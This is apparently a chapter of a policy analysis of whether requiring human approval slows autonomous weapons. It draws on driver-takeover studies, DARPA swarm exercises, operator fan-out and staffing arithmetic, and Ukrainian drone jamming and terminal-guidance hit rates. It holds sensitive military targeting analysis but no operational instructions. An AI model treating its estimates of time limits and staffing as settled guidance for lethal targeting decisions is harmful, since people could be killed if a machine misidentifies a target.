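Some of the most careful measurements of how quickly people grasp a changing scene come from research on partly automated cars, whose drivers may suddenly have to take over after looking away. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips of traffic on a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint. Each person saw 24 clips, which lasted from 1 to 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, they rebuilt the scene by placing cars on an overhead view of the road and marking each one as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

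People's counts of the cars stopped improving measurably after about 7 seconds, and their placement of them after about 12, but their judgement of relative speed was still getting better at 20 seconds. Eye tracking may explain the difference. People glanced at the mirrors often at first, apparently to find the cars, and less often later, when they could watch how each one moved. Someone judging whether a drone is approaching or passing also needs to know how it is moving, which takes longer to work out unless a computer supplies the information.

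Lu and colleagues warned that their results might underestimate the time needed on a real road. The traffic was simple, nobody was drowsy or distracted, and the participants came from an engineering university, where people tend to have good spatial skills. The participants also had to reproduce the scene, not act on it. Training probably helps, though. In *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness*, Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) cited an earlier finding that distracted younger drivers needed at least 8 seconds to become as aware as people who had been driving all along, and found that middle-aged drivers were quicker.

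People also vary a great deal in how quickly they respond. Claims Journal (2017) reported that drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The researchers advised designers to allow for the whole range, not just the average. The same advice applies to weapons. If operators have 10 seconds to respond and take 8 on average, many approvals may still come too late.

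Applying these findings to weapons takes some care, because a distracted driver has to take in a whole scene from nothing, while an air-defence operator has usually been watching the screen for some time. As Scharre described the job, C-RAM's operator only has to confirm that one object is a rocket or mortar round. People may not need full awareness to choose correctly in such cases. In *Take over!*, a follow-up with 32 participants, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) added clips in which a stationary car blocked the lane. Participants then had 5 seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing. How well they could rebuild the scene was only weakly to moderately related to whether they chose correctly.

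Identifying an enemy may be harder than spotting a stopped car, since a dot on a radar screen could be an airliner. A rushed look can also miss a lot. Lu and colleagues cited an older experiment in which radiologists saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second and detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones. With unlimited time they detected 98 and 74 per cent. By analogy, a person with very little time to approve a strike might catch a gross error, such as a missile aimed at an ambulance, but approve a strike on a civilian truck that resembles a military one.

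Operators may not be able to tell how good their quick decisions are. In the 2017 experiment, whether people said they had enough time was not significantly related to how accurately they rebuilt the scene. Armies would therefore need to measure mistakes at different time limits instead of asking crews whether they felt rushed.

The driving results, the Johns Hopkins engineers' 15 seconds and the 9 to 15 seconds that Cooper mentioned all point to something like 10 seconds for a considered decision, although they measure different things and the agreement may be partly luck. A simple yes or no about a single object, from someone already watching it, should take less. Set against that rough standard, the cases so far look like this:

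| Engagement | Time until impact or escape | Time for deciding | Can a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile 1.6 km away at 300 m/s | 5 seconds | Almost none | No |
| Ship against a sea-skimmer seen at 28 km, flying at 850 m/s | 33 seconds | About 11 seconds, on the assumptions above | Sometimes, with fewer chances to fire again |
| Destroyer against a Houthi ballistic missile | 1 to 2 minutes | 9 to 15 seconds | Yes, with a practised crew |
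| Ship against a sea-skimmer seen at 28 km, flying at 300 m/s | 93 seconds | About 71 seconds, on the same assumptions | Yes, for a single missile |
| Attack on a parked vehicle | Until it drives away | Often minutes or hours | Yes |

### The Army's simulated robot company

On land, the best-known evidence that requiring human approval loses fights comes from the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme. DARPA and the US Army used it to simulate a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated machines, which could organise themselves, recognise targets and attack. An expert from the programme described the results at an Army Futures Command conference in October 2020, which reporters could attend only if they did not name the speakers.

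Breaking Defense quoted an expert as saying of simulated swarms that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". The expert said that sending a person a picture of a target and waiting for them to press a button took "an eternity at machine speed", and concluded that "we're going to lose" if "we slow the AI to human speed".

The Breaking Defense article gives no figure for the delay, the number of simulated battles or the losses on either side. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations*, which credits Breaking Defense for its account of the conference, says the interruptions slowed units enough to make them lose to companies with less human involvement. The original article reports no such outcome, and the remark about losing reads more like a prediction than a simulation result.

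Even a clear defeat would be hard to interpret, because the expert spoke both of soldiers constantly interrupting a swarm and of soldiers approving its targets. Constant interruptions may change the swarm's route, formation or whole plan, while target approval affects only the decision to attack. A fair test would have compared a fully autonomous swarm with one that moved and searched freely but waited for permission to attack. Without that comparison, the simulations cannot show how much advantage full autonomy has over human approval of attacks.

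The simulations also left out much of what a human check is meant to catch. Breaking Defense noted that AI could not yet carry out such missions in the "messy real world", only in a radically simplified simulation. If the software in a simulation seldom mistakes a tractor for a tank, a person who checks its choices will catch almost no errors, and the results will show the full delay caused by approval but little of its benefit.

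Speakers at the conference also complained that human control keeps AI from using tactics no human would think of. Programs that learn by playing chess, Go and StarCraft have surprised their opponents with such tactics, although most of the odd ideas they try fail. But a commander could approve a list of enemy vehicles and let the software decide how to reach them. This would still rule out plans that depend on hitting something not on the list, so the complaint would partly apply, but much less than if people had to direct every move.

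Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, objected to what armies would do with the simulation results. According to Smithsonian magazine, he expected partial autonomy and human oversight to "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", and suggested allowing full autonomy only in a few large systems and banning it in weapons aimed at people. His prediction is about how militaries behave, so it could be right even if the simulations proved nothing about speed. In support, the magazine cites a precedent from the strategist Peter Singer: the United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, then adopted it against Japan after Pearl Harbor.

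Not all Army leaders have reached the expert's conclusion. General James Rainey, who took over Army Futures Command in 2022, was enthusiastic about using AI to inform commanders but thought letting it make decisions "would be a disastrous mistake", according to Defense Daily's *AFC Chief ‘All In’ On AI*.

### From air defence to attack

Dozens of armed forces already let guns and missiles fire automatically at incoming threats, but the case for doing so depends on features of air defence that many attacks lack. A defender has to respond before the incoming missile arrives and may lose the ship by acting too late, whereas an attacker who waits usually loses only an opportunity and may get another.

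An article published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, accepts most of the case for speed but distinguishes the fastest engagements from slower ones. It argues that people are too slow to approve or supervise the fastest engagements, and proposes instead that a "human starts the loop" by setting the weapon's limits before switching it on. For drone strikes of the kind then common, however, it says operators have "minutes to hours" to decide and that a human in the loop is the only acceptable arrangement.

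The same article casts doubt on any neat division between defensive and offensive weapons. It argues that if shooting down an aircraft 100 miles away counts as defence, there is no obvious reason to call destroying it at its home airfield an attack. This is a fair objection to rules that depend on the label, but the two cases still differ in the time available to decide, because an aircraft on the ground will not release a bomb in the next few seconds.

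If the test is how much time a human has, some attacks also resemble air defence. Ousborne worried about trucks that could fire cruise missiles and drive off, a tactic he called "shoot and scoot". A crew that finds such a truck preparing to leave may have less time to decide than a destroyer's captain, and troops who come face to face with an armed ground robot may have even less.

Selecting targets is also harder for a machine on land. A ship's computer can do it largely by speed, because few harmless objects cross the sea at 500 knots. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A parked army truck has no such signature, so software has to recognise it by its appearance. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Good results against fast missiles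 over open water are therefore weak evidence of how reliably a weapon would choose targets in a town.

### The slowest stage of a strike

To attack something on land, a force has to find it, identify it, decide to attack it and get a weapon to it. The time each stage takes varies widely between strikes, but the flight alone is often long. A drone travelling at 100 km/h takes 6 minutes to cover 10 km. Taking ten seconds to approve the attack before launch would add less than 3 per cent to that.

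Approval doesn't have to add even those 10 seconds. If the operator studies the target while the drone is on its way and decides before it arrives, the strike finishes no later than it would have without a check. Approval delays a strike only when the next step has to wait for it, as in the Army's Project Convergence exercise, where a person approved each order before it went to the guns.

Approval may occasionally be the slowest stage by far. A blog post, *AI-Driven Army Training*, describes an exercise in which targeting data moved quickly but permission to fire sometimes took about an hour. This is thin evidence, and the post attributes the delay to outdated procedures and caution about risk, not to time spent examining targets. The Army could cut most of this delay by letting a more junior officer approve the strike. Fully autonomous weapons might not help, because somebody would still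 have to authorise their launch, and a headquarters that takes an hour to approve one target might take longer to approve a weapon that chooses its own targets.

A simple model shows how much waiting costs when targets may disappear. Suppose that a target is equally likely to leave at any moment. The share of targets that a delay allows to escape is then:

1 − e^(−delay ÷ average stay)

If targets stay for 10 minutes on average, waiting 10 seconds for approval loses fewer than 2 in every 100, and the operator would make up for that by catching even a modest number of mistakes. If they stay for 30 seconds on average, the same wait loses 28 in every 100, and a 5-second check would still lose 15. An army in that position might reasonably want to shorten the check to a few seconds, or let the weapon attack under supervision, before it considered removing the human altogether.

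## Swarms: how many weapons can one person supervise?

Most of the examples so far have involved one target at a time. A five-second check may matter little for one target but cause a serious delay when someone has to repeat it for dozens of targets in the same minute. General Murray made this point when he doubted that anyone could make 100 separate decisions about an incoming swarm.

Advocates of full autonomy tend to conflate two claims about swarms. The first is that software must coordinate the vehicles, because no one can steer them all. The second is that software must also decide what they attack.

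The first claim is true of any large swarm. Developments Today's *The Pentagon wants autonomy that scales with fewer operators* reports that each patrol of Predator drones keeping continuous watch over an area required nearly 150 personnel. No army could staff hundreds of cheap drones at that rate. In George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026), Nowzari, a researcher whose team is developing software for controlling swarms, says, "If you have one pilot per robot, you've defeated the purpose."

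A swarm can coordinate its own movements without choosing its own targets. Suppose an officer selects five enemy radars and sends 40 drones against them. Software can divide the drones among the radars, keep them from colliding, time their arrival and replace any that are shot down. The officer has made five engagement decisions without steering any drones, and the swarm is semi-autonomous because the officer chose the targets. A single Harpy chooses its own target, even though it coordinates with no other weapon.

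The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon supports this distinction, since it doesn't include dividing up the work. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call that definition the "standard view", which the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share.

However, coordination can turn into target selection during an attack. If a drone's assigned radar has already been destroyed, the software may send it to another of the five approved radars, and a person has still chosen what it hits. But if the software sends it to a sixth radar that nobody has approved, the swarm has made an engagement decision. Programmers can allow drones to switch between approved targets and forbid them from switching to any others.

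### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the fan-out. The usual estimate depends on two quantities. As Crandall (2009) defines them, neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without its operator, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore its performance. The estimate is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

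If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is seven, because the operator can help six others before the first robot needs attention again.

Better automation raises this number quickly. If the robot could work alone for ten minutes, the same 10 seconds of attention would give a fan-out of 61. Software that doesn't choose targets still lengthens neglect time when it avoids obstacles, holds a formation or sends a drone home when its battery runs low.

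The formula is optimistic because it assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator always notices at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time vehicles spend waiting. In a simulation, including this time cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, enough to reduce an estimate of seven to about two. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation.

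Cummings and Mitchell also looked at management by exception, in which software runs the mission and the person steps in only when something needs correcting. Waiting still cut capacity by 36 per cent. A person supervising a swarm on the loop works in much the same way. Giving up individual approvals therefore saves time, but the supervisor still has to follow events well enough to know when to intervene.

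Experiments suggest that one person can supervise fairly few robots when each needs individual attention. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study in which people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. Adding more than about eight robots brought diminishing returns. The study's researchers suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper reports tasks without such a limit.

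An operator can get past this limit by giving orders to groups. According to the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), an operator's workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the controls apply to the whole swarm rather than to each member. In one experiment it covers, people gave about the same number of instructions whatever the size of the swarm. With group control, the formula above no longer limits the number of vehicles, because a single interaction serves many of them.

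### Approving targets one by one

Fan-out measures how many vehicles one person can operate at once, but the number of approvals depends on how many targets the vehicles find. If 200 drones search an area for an hour and find 30 targets, an operator who takes 5 seconds over each will spend two and a half minutes on approvals. The size of the swarm makes no difference unless a larger swarm finds more targets or finds them in quicker succession.

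The difficulty arises when many targets need a decision at once. At 5 seconds each, one person clears 12 targets a minute. If 64 targets need a decision within the same minute, the work adds up to 320 seconds, so at least six people must share it. The general rule, rounded up to a whole number, is:

people needed = targets × seconds per decision ÷ seconds available

| Targets that need a decision within one minute | People needed at 5 seconds each | People needed at 10 seconds each |
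|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 64 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 | 9 | 17 |
| 200 | 17 | 34 |

These are minimum figures. They assume that the operators divide the targets perfectly, that nobody pauses between decisions, and that the targets either appear at an even rate or can be left until an operator is free. Dealing with all 64 targets in 20 seconds would take 16 people.

The alternative is to approve targets as a group. One person might study a formation of 64 drones for 20 seconds and then authorise attacks on all of them. That takes a third of the available minute, and it would take no longer for 100 drones.

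Even individual approval requires far fewer people than flying every weapon by hand. If each hand-flown interceptor needs its own pilot, 64 interceptors need 64 pilots. Automating flight and guidance while keeping individual approval would reduce that to six people, and full autonomy would remove the need for those six as well. Individual approval therefore provides about nine-tenths of the staff savings of full autonomy. The remaining tenth still matters, because those six people would have to be on duty whenever a raid might come.

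### One person and a hundred robots

The best evidence of how one person copes with a large swarm comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six field exercises in mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. At the last one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two people took turns commanding a swarm of drones and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured their workload and concluded firmly, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), that one person can supervise a swarm of 100.

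The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the vehicles directly. The swarm began with a plan the team had prepared. The commander could then add orders, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and either name the vehicles or let software pick suitable ones nearby. The vehicles worked out their own routes. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the orders to the plays a quarterback calls in American football.

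On the main days of the exercise, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that took orders in the same way. The largest swarm had 140 real vehicles and 60 simulated ones, but two commanders ran it together.

The researchers measured workload by recording heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software combined these into a workload estimate, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) reached that level.

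The peaks were much worse. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch every vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. During those 35 minutes, 16.2 per cent of the estimates were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

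If weapons needed approval and a request came in every 5 seconds, 43 requests would arrive during a spell like that. The commander would have to answer them in a hurry, leave them waiting or hand them to someone else. Armies that want a person to approve targets might therefore do better to give that job to someone who is not also managing the swarm.

Several features of the study make the 3 per cent figure uncertain. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might struggle more. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an older model for the visual workload, which one of the commanders considered the largest part of the work. But stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort during the busiest shift, which may have made some moments look more overloaded than they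 were.

One person may be able to direct 100 robots, but the commander relied on other team members to change batteries, watch for accidents and look after the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes the work of an OFFSET team, lists five human roles: a commander, an operator who turned the mission plan into orders, an engineer who monitored the network and the vehicles, a field operations officer and support staff.

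The exercise's most important limitation for the question of human approval is that nobody had to identify a real target. DARPA represented enemies, civilians and explosives with coded tags, similar to large barcodes, which the vehicles' cameras could read easily. A vehicle read a tag, looked up what it stood for and responded by radio. The exercise was a demanding test of whether one person could direct a swarm through a town, but it gave no evidence on whether that person or the software could also tell an army truck from a civilian one 12 times a minute.

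Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, has argued that the machines sometimes do better without human intervention, such as when attacks come from several directions and people react too slowly. That may well be true in an exercise where a tag identifies each enemy, but Chung acknowledged that the programme assumed software would become reliable enough at identifying enemies.

There is similar evidence from delivery drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), by researchers from Oregon State and the delivery company Wing, estimated the workload of people supervising up to 24 drones at a time. Overall workload stayed well below the overload threshold, which was again 60. But delivery drones mostly follow planned routes, and their supervisors never have to decide whether to destroy something.

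### What armed forces actually use

News reports often call any large drone attack a swarm. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, uses the term more narrowly, for several drones that software coordinates to strike a target without an operator's involvement. In July 2026 he said that Russia could launch many drones at once but had not yet achieved swarming in this sense, and that such software exists but "is not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*).

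Pavlenko also said that Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones simultaneously, but they do not arrive together after flying 200 km, which gives Ukraine time to react. In spring 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade* reported an attack of nearly 1,000 drones in a single day. If they were spread evenly over 24 hours, one would arrive every 86 seconds. One person who took 5 seconds to approve a shot at each drone would spend about 83 minutes on approvals.

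Real raids come in waves and hit many places at once, so one person could not defend a country in this way. The number of people needed depends on how many drones arrive in the same minute. If Russia learns to make its drones arrive together, the same 1,000 drones will be far harder to handle.

Ukraine's own swarms have been small. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using software from a company called Swarmer to coordinate attacks, typically with three drones. Soldiers set the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Pavlenko probably doesn't count these attacks when he says swarm software is unproven in combat, because his definition requires drones to attack without an operator's involvement.

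Ukraine has gone further in automating single interceptors. *Next-generation interceptors*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a drone that automates 95 per cent of the work of bringing down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. Ukrainian forces have tested it in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator follows the targets on a screen, selects one and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies out, finds the Shahed and hits it. The ministry does not explain how it arrived at 95 per cent, but the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack.

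Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* says this kind of automation removes the human reaction time that slows air defence against large numbers of fast drones. It mostly removes the reaction time of a pilot flying the interceptor, since an operator still has to click on the target. The newest jet-powered Russian drones fly at up to 600 km/h, so one would cover about 800 metres during a five-second decision. That is a small part of a flight of several hundred kilometres, but it matters more to a slow interceptor with only one chance to catch the drone.

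The next step is to let one operator handle several interceptors. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology body, has said that several companies are working on this. They are developing central control of many drones and direct communication between drones. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that central control is closer to battlefield use, and that the aim is to move the operator from piloting to "oversight". "Oversight" could mean approving each target or merely watching, so it is unclear whether the human would be in the loop or on it.

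Ukraine also plans a system called ALITA, with 64 interceptors. If each interceptor had its own target and each target needed a separate five-second approval, one operator would take 5 minutes and 20 seconds to commit them all. Six operators, or one who approved targets in groups, could do it within a minute. ALITA is still a plan, so its size doesn't show how many interceptors one person can manage during a raid.

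Far larger groups have flown in demonstrations. In October 2016 three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and in 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 drones together. These flights are evidence that software can coordinate more than 100 aircraft, but the drones did not attack anything, so the flights do not show that it can choose targets. The George Mason team hopes that one or two people will manage hundreds of robots, but it has not demonstrated this.

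In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said both sides were already capable of full autonomy but had not used it widely. He expected its use to grow over the following 18 months. One attraction, he said, was that a single operator could strike several targets at once, which would help an army short of soldiers.

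Much of that benefit does not require full autonomy. An operator can also strike several targets at the same time by selecting four vehicles one after another and leaving four drones to fly out and hit them. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* similarly argues that a focus on "collectively intelligent, fully autonomous swarms misses near term gains", and that it would not be technically difficult to give a salvo under one operator some ability to respond to threats automatically.

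### Is approving a group too coarse?

If there is no time to approve 64 targets separately, a person could stay in the loop by approving them together, but critics can fairly object that this is no longer a judgement about any particular target. Someone who studies 64 targets for 20 seconds has less than a third of a second for each. That is little more than radiologists had in the X-ray experiment described earlier, when they missed 30 per cent of obvious cancers.

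How much this matters depends on what the targets have in common. Sixty-four objects that cross the front line together, at the same height and at the speed of a Shahed, are almost certainly part of one attack. A person can judge the formation as a whole, much as a fighter pilot judges a flight of enemy aircraft. A person can't judge sixty-four vehicles on a road this way, because one could be an ambulance even if most are army trucks.

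Larger groups are also more likely to contain a mistake. If the errors are independent and software misidentifies 1 per cent of objects, a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because every drone would run the same software. An unfamiliar type of civilian vehicle could then fool all of them at once. As a result, more groups would contain no mistakes, but a bad group might contain dozens.

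This is a good reason to prefer individual approval when there is time for it, and to keep groups small and uniform when there is not. It is a weak argument for full autonomy, since a fully autonomous swarm would rely on the same software without even the 20-second look. Group approval could still do harm if it made commanders feel more in control than they were. Limits on such approvals belong in the later discussion of intermediate arrangements.

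### Is a swarm too hard to predict?

A swarm's behaviour emerges from many vehicles reacting to one another, so a commander who understands each vehicle may still be surprised by the group. In a mild example from OFFSET, large numbers of vehicles blocked one another's paths when the commander launched many at once. The vehicles were usually supposed to sort this out themselves, but the commander sometimes had to "nudge" them, for instance by making a drone climb before it planned a new route. DARPA is now working on what Developments Today calls "controlled emergence", a way for robots to act as a team without central direction while staying within bounds.

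Such surprises are less dangerous if a person has fixed the list of targets. The drones may take an odd route, get in one another's way or arrive late, but they will still aim only at targets that person chose. They could cause other harm, for example by crashing or by arriving after civilians have moved close to the target.

If the swarm chooses its own targets, the same unpredictability affects what it destroys. Shared information could make this worse. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier and passes the location to the others, several drones might converge on the bus, each treating the first drone's report as confirmation. Engineers could require a second drone to identify the target independently, but two drones with the same software may well make the same mistake.

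A commander who wants to correct a swarm also needs a working connection to it. The OFFSET vehicles used a mobile-phone network that needed a clear line to its base station, and they regularly lost contact among the buildings. On 17 November 2021, in winds of up to 28 miles an hour, the network kept failing for the first hour and a half of the shift, although no enemy was trying to jam it. Each time the network was restarted, every vehicle had to be restarted too.

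## Jamming, lost links and what partial autonomy already delivers

In the OFFSET exercise, the network failed without enemy interference. In Ukraine, both armies work hard to jam each other's drone links, because a drone that needs its pilot for every movement usually crashes without a signal. Once the link is gone, nobody can approve or stop an attack, which is why ARI considered lost communications the strongest case for removing the human.

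The strength of the case for full autonomy depends on when the link fails. Terminal guidance can finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen. If nobody has chosen a target, the drone has to select one itself or abandon the mission, unless its operators can reach it by another kind of link.

### How links fail

A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies that carry a drone's video and its pilot's commands. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, described two Russian jamming methods in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so they cut the link during the drone's final approach. Larger jammers with powerful generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also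 block the signal, especially when a drone descends towards its target.

One Ukrainian drone team lost about 37 per cent of its sorties to radio trouble, according to the records described in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jajcay volunteered with the team for six months in 2024 and 2025, in one of the most heavily contested sectors of the front. Enemy jamming ended 31 per cent of the sorties, Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about ended about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3 per cent.

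### Before and after the choice of target

In 2025, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary attack drones headed for warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A pilot known as Lipa then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone made by a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa's navigator compared the camera image with a map, the two agreed on a building, and Lipa flipped a switch (The New York Times, *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, 2025). The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

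Two people had decided to engage the target before the link failed. If the link had failed while they were still looking for the right building, terminal guidance would have had no target to follow.

The industry's vocabulary blurs this difference. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, found that the label "last mile" autonomy covers two kinds of system. Some weapons make the final choice of target themselves, within narrow limits set by their operators. Others take over only as a fail-safe when the link breaks. But a fail-safe might finish an attack that a person began or search for a target itself, so the label doesn't specify whether a person or the weapon makes the engagement decision.

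An early loss of signal does not always require an autonomous decision. Planners can choose a target such as an oil refinery days before launch. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints and navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. If a drone only has to cross a jammed zone, an autopilot can hold its course until the pilot regains control on the far side.

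The remaining targets are those that move, or that nobody has found yet, in places where the link stays down, such as trucks on a supply road far behind the front. To attack them, a force needs either a weapon that makes its own engagement decisions or a link that jamming cannot cut.

### What terminal guidance does

Terminal guidance on small drones is simpler than the phrase "AI drone" suggests. The pilot flies towards the target area and picks out an object in a magnified part of the video. In the version that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, the pilot flips a switch to put a red square around a truck and hand control to the drone. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone. The software needs to distinguish the object from its background, but it does not need to identify it as a truck or assess whether it is a good target.

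NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, calls its version "pixel lock". In a test that The New York Times watched, the pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a moving car from less than a mile away, and the driver tried for half an hour to shake it off but failed. The conditions were easy, since it was daylight, the car was slow and alone, and no branches or power lines were in the way. The distance from the target at which the company's modules could take control rose from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. The company had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year.

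A longer lock-on range lets the pilot choose a target before the drone reaches the jammers, but the drone then has to fly further after lock-on. At 100 km/h, it takes 14 seconds to cover 400 metres and 72 seconds to cover 2,000. If the link fails just after the pilot locks on from 2,000 metres, nobody can call off the attack in the remaining minute or so, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

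Terminal guidance addresses problems besides jamming. Video and commands can lag by two or three seconds, according to CSIS, which makes a fast vehicle hard to hit manually even with a good signal. Pilots also get tired and frightened. Some of the improvement in the results below would therefore probably appear even without jamming.

### How often guided drones hit

The most quoted figures, from Bondar's study, put the success rate of manually piloted drones at around 10 to 20 per cent and that of drones with autonomous guidance at around 70 to 80 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, which draws on an interview with Bondar, reports that a human selects the target and the software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres. These drones therefore achieved the whole improvement with a human in the loop.

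The figures come from interviews rather than recorded flights. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, and reported that several from different organisations agreed on the numbers. CSIS did not publish how many sorties the figures covered, what the targets were or how heavy the jamming was. Some interviewees also sell the equipment. The study summarises the improvement as "three to four times", which is near the low end of what its own ranges imply, since a rise from 20 to 70 per cent is a 3.5-fold increase and a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is an eightfold one.

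The gain from terminal guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. The same study put the hit rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 per cent, so terminal guidance would improve their results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. In 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent, and predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The study's later estimate is close to that forecast, perhaps because the official was right, or perhaps because people who had heard the forecast repeated it.

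Jajcay's records allow a rough check. The team hit its target and detonated the explosive on 43 per cent of its sorties, and another 37 per cent failed because of radio trouble. If terminal guidance had rescued every drone that lost its signal, and these had then succeeded as often as the drones without radio trouble, the overall rate would have risen to 68 per cent. That estimate is generous because some drones must have lost their signal before the pilot had found a target, but it leaves out any help guidance would have given pilots who simply missed. A rate of around 70 per cent is therefore plausible, though for a team like this one it would be much less than a fivefold improvement.

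Results from individual products are less consistent. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that drones with The Fourth Law's module hit their targets in all 10 early trials but in only about half of a Ukrainian brigade's first 20 combat uses. With so few uses, the true combat rate could easily be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. According to DroneXL (2026), the Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of "over 70%" comes from a sales pamphlet.

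Some soldiers who have used the technology are unimpressed. According to Euromaidan Press' summary of a Forbes report, the commander of a National Guard drone unit called the unit's tests inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from the background, and disputed developers' claims that an 80 per cent hit rate made their drones better than human pilots. A captain in the brigade that flew the Bumblebee at Borysivka told The New York Times that AI-assisted weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

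By 2026 opinion had shifted, and Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, wrote that terminal guidance had "largely solved" the jamming problem that had discouraged Jajcay. The technology spread among short-range drones in 2025 and among fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys in 2026. In August 2026 UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* credited AI-assisted interceptors with success rates "as high as 95%" against aerial targets. That figure is a best case from a photo caption, with no sample or source, and an aircraft against the sky is much easier to follow than a truck under trees. These reports show that Ukraine now relies on the technology, but judging how well it works against ground targets would require a hit rate from recorded attacks.

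### Drones per hit

If every drone has the same chance of success, the average number needed for one hit is:

drones per hit = 1 ÷ success rate

At a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, a force needs 5 to 10 drones for each hit. At 75 per cent, the middle of Bondar's range for guided drones, it needs 1.3. Terminal guidance therefore saves between 3.7 and 8.7 drones per hit. Because even a perfect weapon would need one drone per hit, any later improvement, including full autonomy, could save at most another third of a drone.

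| Success rate by hand | Success rate with terminal guidance | Drones per hit by hand | Drones per hit with guidance | Share of the possible saving already achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (low end in CSIS) | 75% | 10 | 1.3 | 96% |
| 20% (high end in CSIS) | 75% | 5 | 1.3 | 92% |
| 40% (skilled pilots in CSIS) | 75% | 2.5 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | 50% (first combat uses in UAS Vision) | 2.3 | 2 | 25% |

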